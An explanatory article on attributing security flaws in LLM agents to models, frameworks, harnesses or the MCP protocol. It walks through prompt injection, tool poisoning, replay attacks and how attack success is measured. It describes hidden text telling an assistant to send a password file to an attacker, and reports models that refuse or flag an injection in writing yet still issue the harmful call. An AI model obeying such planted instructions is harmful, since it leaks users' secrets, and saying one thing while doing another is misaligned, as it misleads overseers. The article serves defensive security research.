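# Whether security flaws in LLM agents come from shared frameworks or from particular vendors

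## The parts of an agent and the places where a flaw can lie

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) wrapped in software that gives it context, tools and permissions to carry out tasks such as editing a codebase, searching the web or answering email. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are agents that write and run code. A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a model paired with the runtime software that surrounds it. Orchestration code is a general name for that software, which assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

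Agents are worth attacking because they can hold passwords, read private files and act without a person watching each step. Their flaws don't all fit the two categories people often ask about: "framework-level" flaws, which affect every agent built on the same reusable code, and "vendor-specific" flaws, which affect one company but not its competitors. The easiest way to see why is to follow a single request through an agent.

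### One request through an agent

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent with two tools, one that reads files and one that sends web requests. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's contract and check the supplier's address on a public register. The orchestration code first assembles the context, which is the full text that the model will receive. The context contains standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, the employee's request and any earlier conversation. The model returns a tool call, a short structured passage that names the file reader and gives the contract's filename.

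Nothing has happened to any file yet. As Guo and colleagues put it, "a proposal is not an executed action". The orchestration code checks that the call is well formed and allowed by the rules, then opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model receives the longer context and returns its next call, a web request to the register. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call.

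*SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed security architecture for agents, describes the cycle in symbols. At step *k*, the harness (the orchestration code of a finished agent) gives the context *c<sub>k</sub>* to the model *M*, which returns the response *r<sub>k</sub>* = *M*(*c<sub>k</sub>*). If *r<sub>k</sub>* contains a tool call (*t<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>k</sub>*), where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the tool and *a<sub>k</sub>* its arguments, the harness executes the call and includes the result in the next context, *c<sub>k+1</sub>*. In this description, the model affects the outside world only through *r<sub>k</sub>*, and outside text affects the model only through *c<sub>k</sub>*. *SafeHarness* assumes an attacker who cannot modify the model's weights or the harness code but can plant text that ends up in the context.

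Suppose the supplier's contract contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI assistant to open the company's password file and send the contents to a web address. The file reader works as intended, and the instruction enters the context alongside the employee's request. If the model returns a call to open the password file and then a web request containing the passwords, and the orchestration code runs both, the attacker gets the passwords. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a similar case in which a coding assistant reads a software project's README file and follows its instructions to download and run a malicious program. The paper attributes the failure to trusting retrieved content and executing tool calls without checking them.

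Any one of several changes would have protected the passwords. The model could have ignored the hidden line, the orchestration code could have refused to send a private file to an unknown address, the web tool could have been limited to the public register, or a setting could have made the employee approve every outgoing request. The incident alone is not enough to locate the flaw in one of these parts.

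### The layers and who controls them

| Layer | Its part in the contract example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Returns text, including proposed tool calls | The company that trains or serves the model |
| Framework | Supplies reusable code for the cycle of model calls and tool calls | The project or company that maintains the code |
| Harness | Adds the agent's own instructions, checks and permission rules | The company that ships the agent |
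| Protocol | Fixes the form of messages between the agent and outside tools | The body that maintains the standard |
| Tools | Read the file and send the web request | The agent's maker, an outside developer or the user |
| Deployment settings | Say which tools are on, what they may reach and when a person must approve | The person or organisation that runs the agent |

A framework is reusable orchestration code on which developers build many different agents; LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw are examples. *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* (Chase, 2025) gives the LangChain maintainers' distinction between a framework and a harness. A framework supplies abstractions, such as a standard form of the agent loop, while a harness comes with default prompts, planning tools and access to a file system, though Chase admits that the lines are blurry. LangChain's harness, DeepAgents, builds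 on the LangChain framework, so a flaw in the framework can reach the harness and whatever people build with it.

Other papers divide the stack differently. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed runtime defence, uses three layers: the model's context, the harness, and the files, credentials and other assets on the host computer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses seven, including one for governance. Two papers can therefore place the same flaw in different layers, so readers comparing them have to look at the flaw's mechanism rather than its label.

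*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness alone into eight components and draws a distinction between sandboxes and permissions that is important for security. A sandbox sets the boundary that a running process cannot cross, such as a single project folder. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take inside that boundary without asking. Either can fail while the other works, since an agent in a sound sandbox can still delete everything in its own folder, and a cautious approval policy does not stop a process that has already escaped. If a company reports only a "security layer", its customers cannot tell which of these failures they face.

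Control can be split even within one product. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of how Codex builds a prompt. The program on the user's computer determines the standing instructions and the list of tools. The server that runs the model puts these in order and controls the content of a further system message. Some tools come with Codex, some from the server and some from the user. The sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools the user connects from outside must enforce their own limits. In the contract example, it would therefore matter who supplied the web tool that sent the passwords.

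The word "vendor" covers two roles. A model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, trains or serves the language model. An agent vendor ships the finished agent. Anthropic plays both roles when a customer runs Claude Code with a Claude model, but different companies often fill them. Codex, for example, can run other companies' models through a compatible interface (InfoQ, *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals*, 2026). Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of mobile-app programming on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% inside the code editor Cursor and 2% inside OpenCode, an open-source harness. The comparison shows how differently one model can perform in two agents, but it does not cleanly measure harness quality because it did not equalise computing effort.

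A vendor-specific flaw is a weakness that appears in one company's model or product but not in comparable ones. The term is useful only when it is clear whether the flaw is in the model or the product. For example, "a flaw at Anthropic" could mean a flaw in the Claude models, which may also affect Cursor users, or a flaw in the code of Claude Code, which probably does not affect them.

Even this boundary is slightly blurred. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train some models further for use with particular harnesses. Codex also has different standing instructions for different models, so switching the model may change the prompt too, which complicates any test meant to vary only the model.

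### The Model Context Protocol

Agents connect to many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The Model Context Protocol specification defines three roles: the host is the application that contains the model, a client is a connector inside the host, and a server is a service that offers tools or data. For each tool, the server supplies a description and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts. The host places both in the context so that the model can choose a tool. Text from an outside party therefore enters the context before the user's task begins.

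No single model provider owns the standard. In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced that the protocol was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. By July 2026 the main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but a mistake at this layer would clearly spread widely.

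The specification calls for hosts to treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool runs. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The same limit applies to the labels a server can attach to its tools, such as read-only, so whoever writes the host has to do the checking in both cases. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog states that every such label is a hint, which a malicious server can falsify.

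### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and attack success

The hidden line in the contract is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker can type the text to the agent (direct prompt injection) or place it in something the agent will retrieve, such as a web page, an email or, in this case, a contract (indirect prompt injection). This works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. Codex, for example, labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the label only guides the model, and a low-priority sentence can still steer the output.

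Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description, schema or output. Instead of doctoring the contract, an attacker could publish a web-request tool whose description tells the model to read the password file before every use and paste its contents into a "notes" argument. The employee might never see that description. Even if the company inspected the tool first, the attacker could change it afterwards, which is known as a rug pull. MCP servers can legitimately change their list of tools during a session, so a change alone does not prove an attack.

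Studies usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of scored attempts that meet the study's definition of success. If researchers test an agent on the doctored contract 100 times, discard 10 runs that crashed, and find that the agent leaked the passwords in 27 of the remaining 90, the ASR is 30%.

The oracle is the rule or instrument used to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on it. One study might count a success as soon as the model returns the harmful web request. Another might count one only when the passwords arrive at the attacker's server, in which case a harness that blocks the request would lower the ASR. *AGATE*, for example, scores its sanitised experiments by the arguments and destination recorded in the tool call, not by what happens outside. Because an ASR describes a model in a particular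 harness, with particular settings, under a particular attack and oracle, it is risky to quote one as a property of the model alone.

### Four possible findings

Researchers who trace a working attack to its cause can arrive at four different findings, and each calls for a different repair.

The flaw may lie in one provider's model. Researchers can check this with a model swap, in which they run the same agent with several companies' models and give each the doctored contract. If only one company's model sends the passwords, the customer can switch models or the provider can retrain that one. Until one of them does, any vendor's agent that uses the model may be exposed.

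Alternatively, models from all providers may sometimes obey the hidden line. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's design advice is that whoever operates an agent must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a precaution rather than a measurement, and models could still differ greatly in how often they obey. But if they all share the weakness, changing the provider can at best lower the risk. Limits in the orchestration code can prevent the damage, but the models would still have the weakness, and it could cause harm in another agent that lacks those limits.

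A flaw in shared orchestration code is a framework-level flaw in the strict sense, because the agents built on that framework share it and a change to the framework would remove it. For example, a framework might pass the model's output to a command line without checking it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 remote-code-execution flaws across 11 frameworks, with real exploits. Such flaws let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. A library update fixes the code for everyone who installs it, while replacing the model leaves the flaw in place.

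The remaining possibility is that several companies have each written a similar flaw into their own products. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, reports such a pattern in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". By his account, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default. Neither decision was wrong alone, but together they leaked secrets. Meged suspects the cause is an architectural assumption shared across the industry. He is one researcher, at a company whose business is finding such holes, so his diagnosis needs independent support. If he is right, each agent vendor has to repair its own code, because no single library update will fix all the products.

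The choice between "framework-level" and "vendor-specific" leaves out weaknesses common to all models and mistakes that several vendors made independently. Both are easy to misclassify. If someone tests five models in one framework and all five fail, they may blame the framework for a weakness the models share. Someone who examines a single product may call its flaw vendor-specific only because nobody has checked competing products. More than one finding can also be true of the same attack, as in the contract example, where the theft required both a model that obeyed and code that allowed the outgoing request.

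The volume of research also doesn't show which cause is most frequent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with what Hossain et al. call the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with the action layer, which includes tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. These papers therefore offer far more evidence about how models respond to hostile text than about flaws in the code that carries out their actions.

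Some flaws have to be fixed in the protocol itself. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to check which authorization server issued a response before they use the login code in it. This prevents an attacker from making a client confuse one server with another, which a better model would not have done. But a protocol fix can also create work for developers. Akamai, which sells security services, credits the revision with ending protocol-level session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a connection already in progress, but warns that developers must now build some of the boundaries around stored state themselves. Mistakes there could allow workflow hijacking and access to other customers' data, according to SecurityWeek's report on the analysis. One weakness in the protocol could then be replaced by similar weaknesses in many companies' code.

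## What changing one component can and cannot show

To tell the four findings apart, researchers usually change one component of the agent, repeat the attack and see whether the result changes. A model swap changes only the model, and a framework swap changes only the framework. A crossed test runs every chosen model in every chosen framework. All three designs can rule out some explanations, but if an attack works in every combination, even a complete crossed test cannot distinguish a weakness common to all the models from a mistake common to all the frameworks.

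### Which explanations each design excludes

If models from five companies all send the passwords in the contract example, the flaw cannot lie in one provider's model alone, but it could still lie in the framework or in a weakness the models share. Testing a sixth model would not help much, because it should fail under either explanation. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) inferred a framework-level cause after their attacks on OpenClaw worked with models from five other companies, but swapping models could not have established that by itself.

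If only one of the five models sends the passwords, the weakness to this attack is not common to all of them, though a differently worded line might have worked on the others. This result does not show that the framework is sound. The other four models never output a request to send the file, so those runs never reached the point at which the framework could have refused it.

Swapping the framework has the opposite limitation, because it tests only one model. If that model leaks the passwords in all five frameworks, the flaw is not peculiar to one framework. But other models may or may not share the weakness, and all five frameworks may lack the same check. If the model leaks the passwords in only one framework, its weakness is not enough by itself to cause the leak. Something about that framework matters, but the swap does not show what.

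Swapping one framework for another changes many things at once. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness by three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the model's actions and records the results, and one decides when to stop. When Wang, Zhao and Ding compared five harnesses on medical tasks, each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules. They note that comparing whole harnesses does not separate these mechanisms. Their study measured task performance and had no attacker, but a security researcher who swaps frameworks has the same problem.

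A crossed test combines the two swaps, and the pattern of successes narrows the possibilities further.

| Where the attack works | What this excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every model in every framework | A flaw in only one provider's model or only one framework | A weakness common to the models, the same flaw in every framework, or both |
| One model in every framework | A weakness common to all models; a flaw in only one framework | A flaw in that provider's model, which every framework lets through |
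| Every model in one framework | A flaw in only one provider's model; the same flaw in every framework | A flaw in that framework, perhaps together with a weakness common to the models |
| One model in one framework | Any explanation in which one component is enough by itself | A combination of that model and that framework |

Some failures occur only when a particular framework and model are combined, at least in ordinary tasks. *MASEval* (2026), a study of how models perform in different frameworks, describes failures caused by a framework's conventions, such as requiring a tool call or formatting error messages in a certain way, in combination with a particular model's tendencies.

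### Measuring the effects in a crossed test

Real attacks seldom work always or never, so a crossed test usually produces a table of attack success rates. A standard way to analyse such a table is the additive model:

*Y*(*f*, *m*) = *μ* + *α<sub>f</sub>* + *β<sub>m</sub>* + *γ<sub>fm</sub>*

Here *Y*(*f*, *m*) is the ASR of model *m* in framework *f*, and *μ* is the mean over all pairs. The framework effect *α<sub>f</sub>* is the framework's average minus *μ*, and the model effect *β<sub>m</sub>* is the model's average minus *μ*. The interaction *γ<sub>fm</sub>* is what remains of *Y*(*f*, *m*) after subtracting *μ* and both effects. If the interaction is zero for every pair, switching from one framework to another changes the ASR by the same number of percentage points for every model.

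*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calculates the interaction directly by subtracting the model's average and the framework's average from a pair's score, then adding back the overall mean. The scores measured how often agents finished a task properly, without any attack, and a pair's interaction could be positive on one benchmark and negative on another. An interaction that appears with one set of attacks may therefore not hold for another.

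Wang and colleagues add a fifth term for the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. Without repeated runs, researchers cannot separate this variation from the interaction, and can mistake chance for an incompatibility between a model and a framework. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses, three times each. On average across their four types of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%.

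These percentages describe the particular models and harnesses in the test, and they can change considerably with a different selection. On the tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness produced 1.45 times as much variance in scores as changing the model when they included three of the models, but only 0.64 times as much when they included all five. Adding two models therefore reversed which factor mattered more. Individual interactions also depend on the selection. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compared ten models in seven harnesses, removing one model reduced one pair's interaction from 4.62 points to 1.92, although nothing about that pair had changed.

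### From hidden text to harm

The additive model describes where success rates differ, but it does not describe how an attack happens. For that, it helps to multiply the probabilities of the steps:

P(harm) = P(payload enters the context) × P(model issues the call) × P(call is executed)

The payload is the attacker's text, such as the hidden line in the contract. The second probability is conditional on the payload having entered the context, and the third is conditional on the model having issued the harmful call.

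Different layers affect each of the three factors. Whether the payload enters depends on the tools that fetch outside text, the protocol that carries it, the deployment settings for which sources the agent may read, and any filter in the orchestration code. Whether the model issues the call depends mainly on the model, although the framework writes part of the prompt and may influence the answer. Whether the call is executed depends on the orchestration code, including its permission checks and sandbox, and on settings such as a requirement for human approval. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a layer that reduces any one of them to zero prevents the harm.

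In this invented example, the payload always enters the context. Model 1 obeys it 50% of the time and model 2 obeys it 5%. Framework A executes every call, while framework B executes one in five harmful calls.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 50% | 5% |
| Framework B | 10% | 1% |

Moving from framework A to framework B lowers the ASR by 40 percentage points for model 1 and by only 4 points for model 2, but divides it by five for both. The framework's effect therefore depends on the model when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio.

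Under the additive model, these rates show an interaction between framework and model. The mean of the four rates is 16.5%. Framework A averages 11 points above the mean and model 1 averages 13.5 points above it, so without an interaction the pair should have an ASR of 41%, 9 points below the real figure. The same sum gives model 2 in framework B an ASR of −8%, which is impossible. The interaction makes up the difference and accounts for about a fifth of all the variation in the table. Yet B blocks four in five harmful calls whichever model issues them, so nothing in the mechanism connects the two components.

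Statisticians have long known that whether two causes appear to interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two risk factors multiply each other's effects exactly, their joint effect is always more than the sum of the separate ones. In the example, starting from the safest pair at 1%, switching to model 1 adds 9 percentage points and switching to framework A adds 4, but doing both adds 49. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which the causes multiply. A standard regression finds a significant interaction, which disappears when the analyst takes the logarithm of the outcome.

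Researchers who record only success or failure often use logistic regression, which compares odds (the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails). Comparing odds would not remove the interaction from the example either, because moving from A to B divides the odds by 9 for model 1 and by about 5.2 for model 2. A claim that "the framework effect depends on the model" is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure the effect.

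The best scale depends on the purpose. A company choosing a framework should look at the difference in percentage points, which shows how many attacks the change would prevent. That is 40 in every 100 with model 1 and 4 in every 100 with model 2. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) cites a similar consensus in epidemiology that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. A researcher looking for the mechanism may learn more from the ratio, because a constant factor of five suggests a filter that works the same way for every model. But ratios are unstable when rates are low. If one attack in 100 succeeds against model 2 in framework B, one more success would double the rate.

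Transforming the outcome can remove some interactions by making the effects additive, but *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that this is impossible when a treatment helps one group on average and harms another. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports such reversals in agent security after running the same tasks with eight models in three frameworks. The framework that was safer for one model could be less safe for another, with differences of up to 15 points. If these reversals are not due to chance, a filter like the one in framework B cannot explain them, and the frameworks must affect some models differently from others, perhaps through their prompts or the format of their tool calls.

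### Why variation is not cause

Suppose the researchers in the invented example had compared framework A with a framework C, which also executes every call, instead of with B. The ASRs would be 50% and 5% in both frameworks, so the framework effect would be zero and the model would account for all the variation. The researchers might report that the framework makes no difference, even though adding B's filter to either framework would prevent four-fifths of the successful attacks, and a rule against sending private files to unknown addresses could prevent all of them.

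A framework effect measures the differences among the frameworks tested. If they all lack the same check, its absence produces no difference among them, however important the check is. For example, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) found nearly equal attack success rates in nine frameworks, none of which deliberately checked tool descriptions. Likewise, if every model obeyed the hidden line half the time, the model effect would be zero, even though a model that ignored the line would stop the attack.

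*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that contains no malicious text. An agent looks up order 1837 for one task, and an attacker or a faulty cache later delivers that genuine result during a separate task, which is to cancel order 2941. The agent acts on the wrong result and cancels order 1837. Zhi and colleagues tested this kind of replay with eight models in three frameworks and seven scenarios, usually ten times per combination, and counted how often it led to a wrong final state, such as the wrong order being cancelled.

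The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation, the framework for 0.7% and the interaction between them for about 1%. The models' average error rates ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the three frameworks' averages all fell between 60.7% and 68.6%. The framework did have a large effect in some cases. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in LlamaIndex but failed every time in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Still, someone with only these figures would probably tell developers to choose a better model and ignore the framework.

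Zhi and colleagues then added checks to the software that passes results and actions between the model and its tools. They tested three separately:

- Call-ID binding rejects a result unless its identifier matches the call that the current task is waiting for.
- One-shot tickets let each result authorise only one action that changes anything.
- World-state epochs reject actions that rely on an outdated state of the file or other object.

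The checks were tested with GPT-5.5 in LlamaIndex, where the attacks had caused errors in 70% to 100% of trials without them. Each check reduced the errors to zero in all five versions of the attack tested. Changing the framework therefore eliminated the errors, even though the choice of framework had accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Swapping one original framework for another could hardly have shown that such a change would work, because none of them reliably prevented replay.

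Zhi and colleagues also recorded separately whether the misplaced result reached the model, whether the model proposed a wrong action, whether the software accepted it, and whether the final state was wrong. With call-ID binding, the result never reached the model. The other two checks stopped the software from executing the wrong action but did not make the model harder to fool. The result still reached GPT-5.5, which still proposed the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials.

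Calling this purely a framework problem would be just as misleading. Claude Opus 5 avoided nearly all of the cross-task errors without any of the added checks, so changing the model can also prevent much of the harm. That resistance has limits, because Zhi and colleagues also replayed results that concerned the right file but were out of date, already used or in the wrong order. For each of these attacks, at least 21 of the 24 model and framework pairs failed in every trial. The two remedies are still compatible, as they were in the contract example. Asking whether the model or the framework is "the" cause assumes that only one change could have prevented the harm.

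### Adding the suspected fix

A stronger test is an intervention, in which researchers add only the fix they suspect is missing and repeat the exploit. In the contract example, they could add a rule against sending private files to unknown addresses and leave the model, tools, prompts and contract unchanged. If the passwords leaked in half of the earlier trials and now never leak, the rule's absence was necessary for the harm in that agent. Unlike a framework swap, this test changes only the mechanism in question.

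Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a small harness for this type of comparison in medical tasks. It lets them switch off planning, context management or direct access to tool descriptions while the rest of the harness stays the same. Switching off a component can mislead if that component rarely runs. Context management, for example, summarises old messages when the context gets too long, but in the ordinary harnesses this happened in only 2% to 5% of episodes. Switching it off there could have made little difference, however useful it is for long tasks. In MH-Lab, they reduced the space available for input so that summarisation would run. Without it, the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, mostly because the history overflowed the available space.

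If an attack fails after researchers add a permission check, the check may have blocked it, or the model may not have issued the harmful call that time. Logs of each stage can show which happened. If the model obeys the payload only 5% of the time, it will issue an average of 0.5 harmful calls in ten trials, so ten trials without harm show almost nothing about the check.

The intervention must also include ordinary work, because an agent that refuses every request would block attacks but be useless. Zhi and colleagues followed each blocked replay with a legitimate action. None of their three checks blocked these actions, and the agent completed them in every valid trial. They also tried a simpler rule that compared only the identity of the object, such as the file's name. It stopped results from one task being used in another, but when the attacker replayed an old result for the same file,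 the error rate was still 100%. A fix that blocks one version of an exploit may therefore miss the underlying flaw, so researchers should repeat the test with other versions.

Interventions can also show how much a model's errors depend on the information it receives. When Zhi and colleagues replayed an approval to share a file, telling GPT-5.5 that the authorisation had since been revoked reduced the error rate from 100% to 20%. Marking a very old result with its age and version reduced it to 60%. The model could use these warnings, but not reliably, and in one failed trial its response never mentioned the revocation. The runtime checks did not depend on the model using the warnings.

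Many security papers propose a fix without running this test. Cai and colleagues explain how each of their proposed defences would block an exploit, but do not report repeating the exploits with the defences in place. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a scanner over their poisoned tool descriptions, which measured detection but not how many of the attacks would still have succeeded with the scanner installed. These proposals may well work, but they are predictions and deserve less confidence than test results.

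A successful intervention is evidence mainly about the setup in which it was tested. Zhi and colleagues tested their defences with one model in one framework. Call-ID binding should work with other models, because it rejects the result before the model receives it, but another framework would need its own implementation, which could have mistakes. Repeating the exploit with and without the fix across several models would show whether the fix depends on the model, and repeating it across several agents built on the same framework would show whether they share the flaw. Researchers need both tests before they can attribute a flaw to the framework.

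This kind of evidence also has a practical bias. Outside researchers can edit an open-source framework and rerun an attack the same day, but they cannot retrain a closed model. This makes repairs easier to demonstrate in the framework than in the model, regardless of which is the better place to make them.

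## How an exploit is shown to have worked

Researchers learn little from swapping a model or adding a permission check unless they can determine whether the attack worked. The choice of oracle, the test used to decide this, affects the measured attack success rate and can change which part of the agent appears to be at fault.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers usually plant a fake secret for the agent to steal. The table lists the evidence they can collect, from weakest to strongest.

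| Evidence | In the contract example | What could still prevent the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The model says it will comply | It writes that it will send the passwords | It may never issue a call |
| The model issues a matching tool call | Its output names the web tool and the attacker's address | The orchestration code may refuse the call |
| The orchestration code dispatches the call | The web tool receives the request | The tool may fail, or the network may block it |
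| An outside server records contact | A request reaches the attacker's address | The request may not contain the passwords |
| The planted secret arrives | The server receives the passwords | Nothing |

A model's text is a poor guide to its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The wording differed slightly between the two versions because the second mentioned the tools. The runs were also separate, so the models weren't contradicting themselves within one answer.

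*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of seven open-weight models, describes models that issue a retrieval call and then decline the request in writing. It concludes that "written refusal cannot certify that the call was withheld". Shaikh and Montaruli found something similar with tool poisoning. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection in writing and then issued the harmful call. A researcher who read only the text might have counted all four as failed attacks.

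A tool call is better evidence, but it still needs interpretation. Gupta and colleagues applied fixed rules to each call's name and arguments, and these rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls partly because it seldom used tools. It issued a call for 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The agents had no orchestration layer beyond the tool definitions, so the results are evidence about the models, not about what a framework would have stopped.

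### How the oracle affects the apparent cause

In the earlier invented example, framework B blocked four in five harmful calls. If researchers counted issued calls instead of executed ones, they would miss that protection, and the two frameworks would seem identical. Someone who tested only framework B and counted only executed calls could credit the models with resistance that came from the framework.

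When Shaikh and Montaruli tested the AG2 framework, the models issued the calls specified in the poisoned descriptions, but AG2's executor, the code that runs the calls, rarely completed those that would have sent data out. Only 37 of 810 attacks succeeded, and no requests reached the researchers' server. An oracle that counted issued calls would not have detected this effect. Shaikh and Montaruli nonetheless warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, because the protection is a side effect of how AG2 connects to tools.

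A failed attack can be just as misleading. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 attack scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. As a result, 250 runs stopped before the agent had called the model, and Shaikh and Montaruli scored them as resistant. Those runs are evidence that the framework blocked the attack, but they don't show whether the models would have resisted it. Without them, Pydantic AI's ASR would be 25.0% instead of 16.6%, although the two figures cover different mixes of scenarios. An attacker might get past this check by choosing another name.

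### A planted secret and a canary server

Shaikh and Montaruli designed their tool-poisoning study so that a theft could leave a record outside the agent. They combined 45 scenarios with 18 models and 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and the plain OpenAI API), which gives 9,720 combinations. The test environment had four parts:

- A shared folder contained files with a unique marker, which served as the planted secret.
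- A legitimate MCP server offered three tools for files and two for web requests.
- A malicious MCP server offered tools with poisoned descriptions.
- A canary server logged every web request it received. No ordinary task gave the agent a reason to contact it.

In each run, the agent received a harmless request, and the test software recorded every tool call and response. An automatic oracle then searched the transcript and the malicious server's log for dispatched calls that contained the canary server's address or the secret, or that read the planted file. It searched both because several frameworks replace tool names in the transcript with coded versions, so the transcript alone would have missed some attacks. The oracle also searched the canary server's log for requests that arrived during the run.

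Either check was enough for a success. If the model issued a call but the framework never dispatched it, the attack counted as a failure. Shaikh and Montaruli then sorted the 2,113 successes by their strongest evidence:

| Strongest evidence | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatched call, with no contact recorded | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| Contact with the canary server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
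| The secret reached the canary server | 255 | 12.1% |

The overall attack success rate was 22.9%. For the same runs, it would have been 8.1% if success required contact with the canary server, and 2.8% if the secret had to arrive. Shaikh and Montaruli note that earlier tool-poisoning benchmarks counted the calls that models intended to make, and that one of them reported rates of up to 72.8%. That figure is not comparable with the 2.8%, although both are called attack success rates.

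The strictest figure may not be the most accurate, because many of the dispatched calls could not have produced a record at the canary server. Only the two web tools on the legitimate server could reach it. In 290 of the calls that could not, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network traffic. In another 1,067, it put the canary server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which were stand-ins that only logged the call and returned a dummy answer. The remaining 14 involved tools that the scenario had forbidden.

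These cases vary in seriousness. An agent that reads a password file has gone beyond its task, but the attacker doesn't have the passwords yet. If the agent calls a tool on a malicious server, whoever controls that server receives the arguments. Among the 1,067 calls, any that contained the secret would have been a completed theft in a real attack, even though the canary server recorded nothing. The three categories don't show how many calls contained it. The share of verified thefts therefore depends partly on which tool each scenario told the model to use, not just on how well the models or frameworks resisted.

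The canary server also recorded contact in 13 attacks for which the oracle had found no matching call in the transcript or the malicious server's log. Shaikh and Montaruli describe all 742 attacks with a recorded contact as doubly confirmed, but only 729 of them were detected by both checks.

The oracle was built to detect data theft. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure other harms, such as altered files or disrupted services, so an agent that deleted a project on a poisoned tool's instructions could still have passed the test.

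### How reliable the verdicts are

Shaikh and Montaruli checked the oracle by hand, rereading 1,259 transcripts from all twelve set-ups, including every disputed verdict and a control sample. They report that their judgments "converged on the oracle's verdicts", but give no rate of agreement. The check makes gross errors unlikely, but it can't give an error rate for the whole study because they deliberately overrepresented disputed cases.

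They also searched the transcripts of all the failed attacks for the secret, in case it had gone somewhere other than the canary server, and found no such leaks. A search for an exact marker could still miss a secret that the model had encoded before sending it.

Shaikh and Montaruli then reran all the combinations with the same code and model versions. The overall ASR changed by 0.1 percentage points, no framework's ASR changed by more than 1.6 points, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts were identical. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance because most attacks fail. Two independent runs, each with an ASR of 22.9%, would match on about 65% of verdicts.

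The other 6.5% amounts to 635 changed verdicts, a large number compared with the 2,113 successes. If all of these were switches between success and failure, about half must have gone each way, because the overall success rate barely changed. Around 15% of the successes in one run would then have failed in the other. The averages are stable, but a single result for one model in one framework is much weaker evidence.

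Shaikh and Montaruli excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and produced no verdict from the main attack success rate. They calculated that counting every error as a failed attack would lower the overall rate from 22.9% to 22.4%, and counting every error as a success would raise it to 24.9%. The errors therefore have fairly little effect on the overall rate.

The errors matter more for particular frameworks and models. CrewAI's ASR could be anywhere from 23.4% to 33.9%, a range of 10.5 points, while the nine frameworks with similar rates differed by less than three. For Claude Fable 5, the range is 0.4% to 13.5%, but the upper figure is implausible because it counts errors as successful attacks, and these errors occurred when the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Excluding these runs is also questionable, because a customer would benefit from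 the filter. If researchers count them as resistance, they should credit the provider's service rather than the model.

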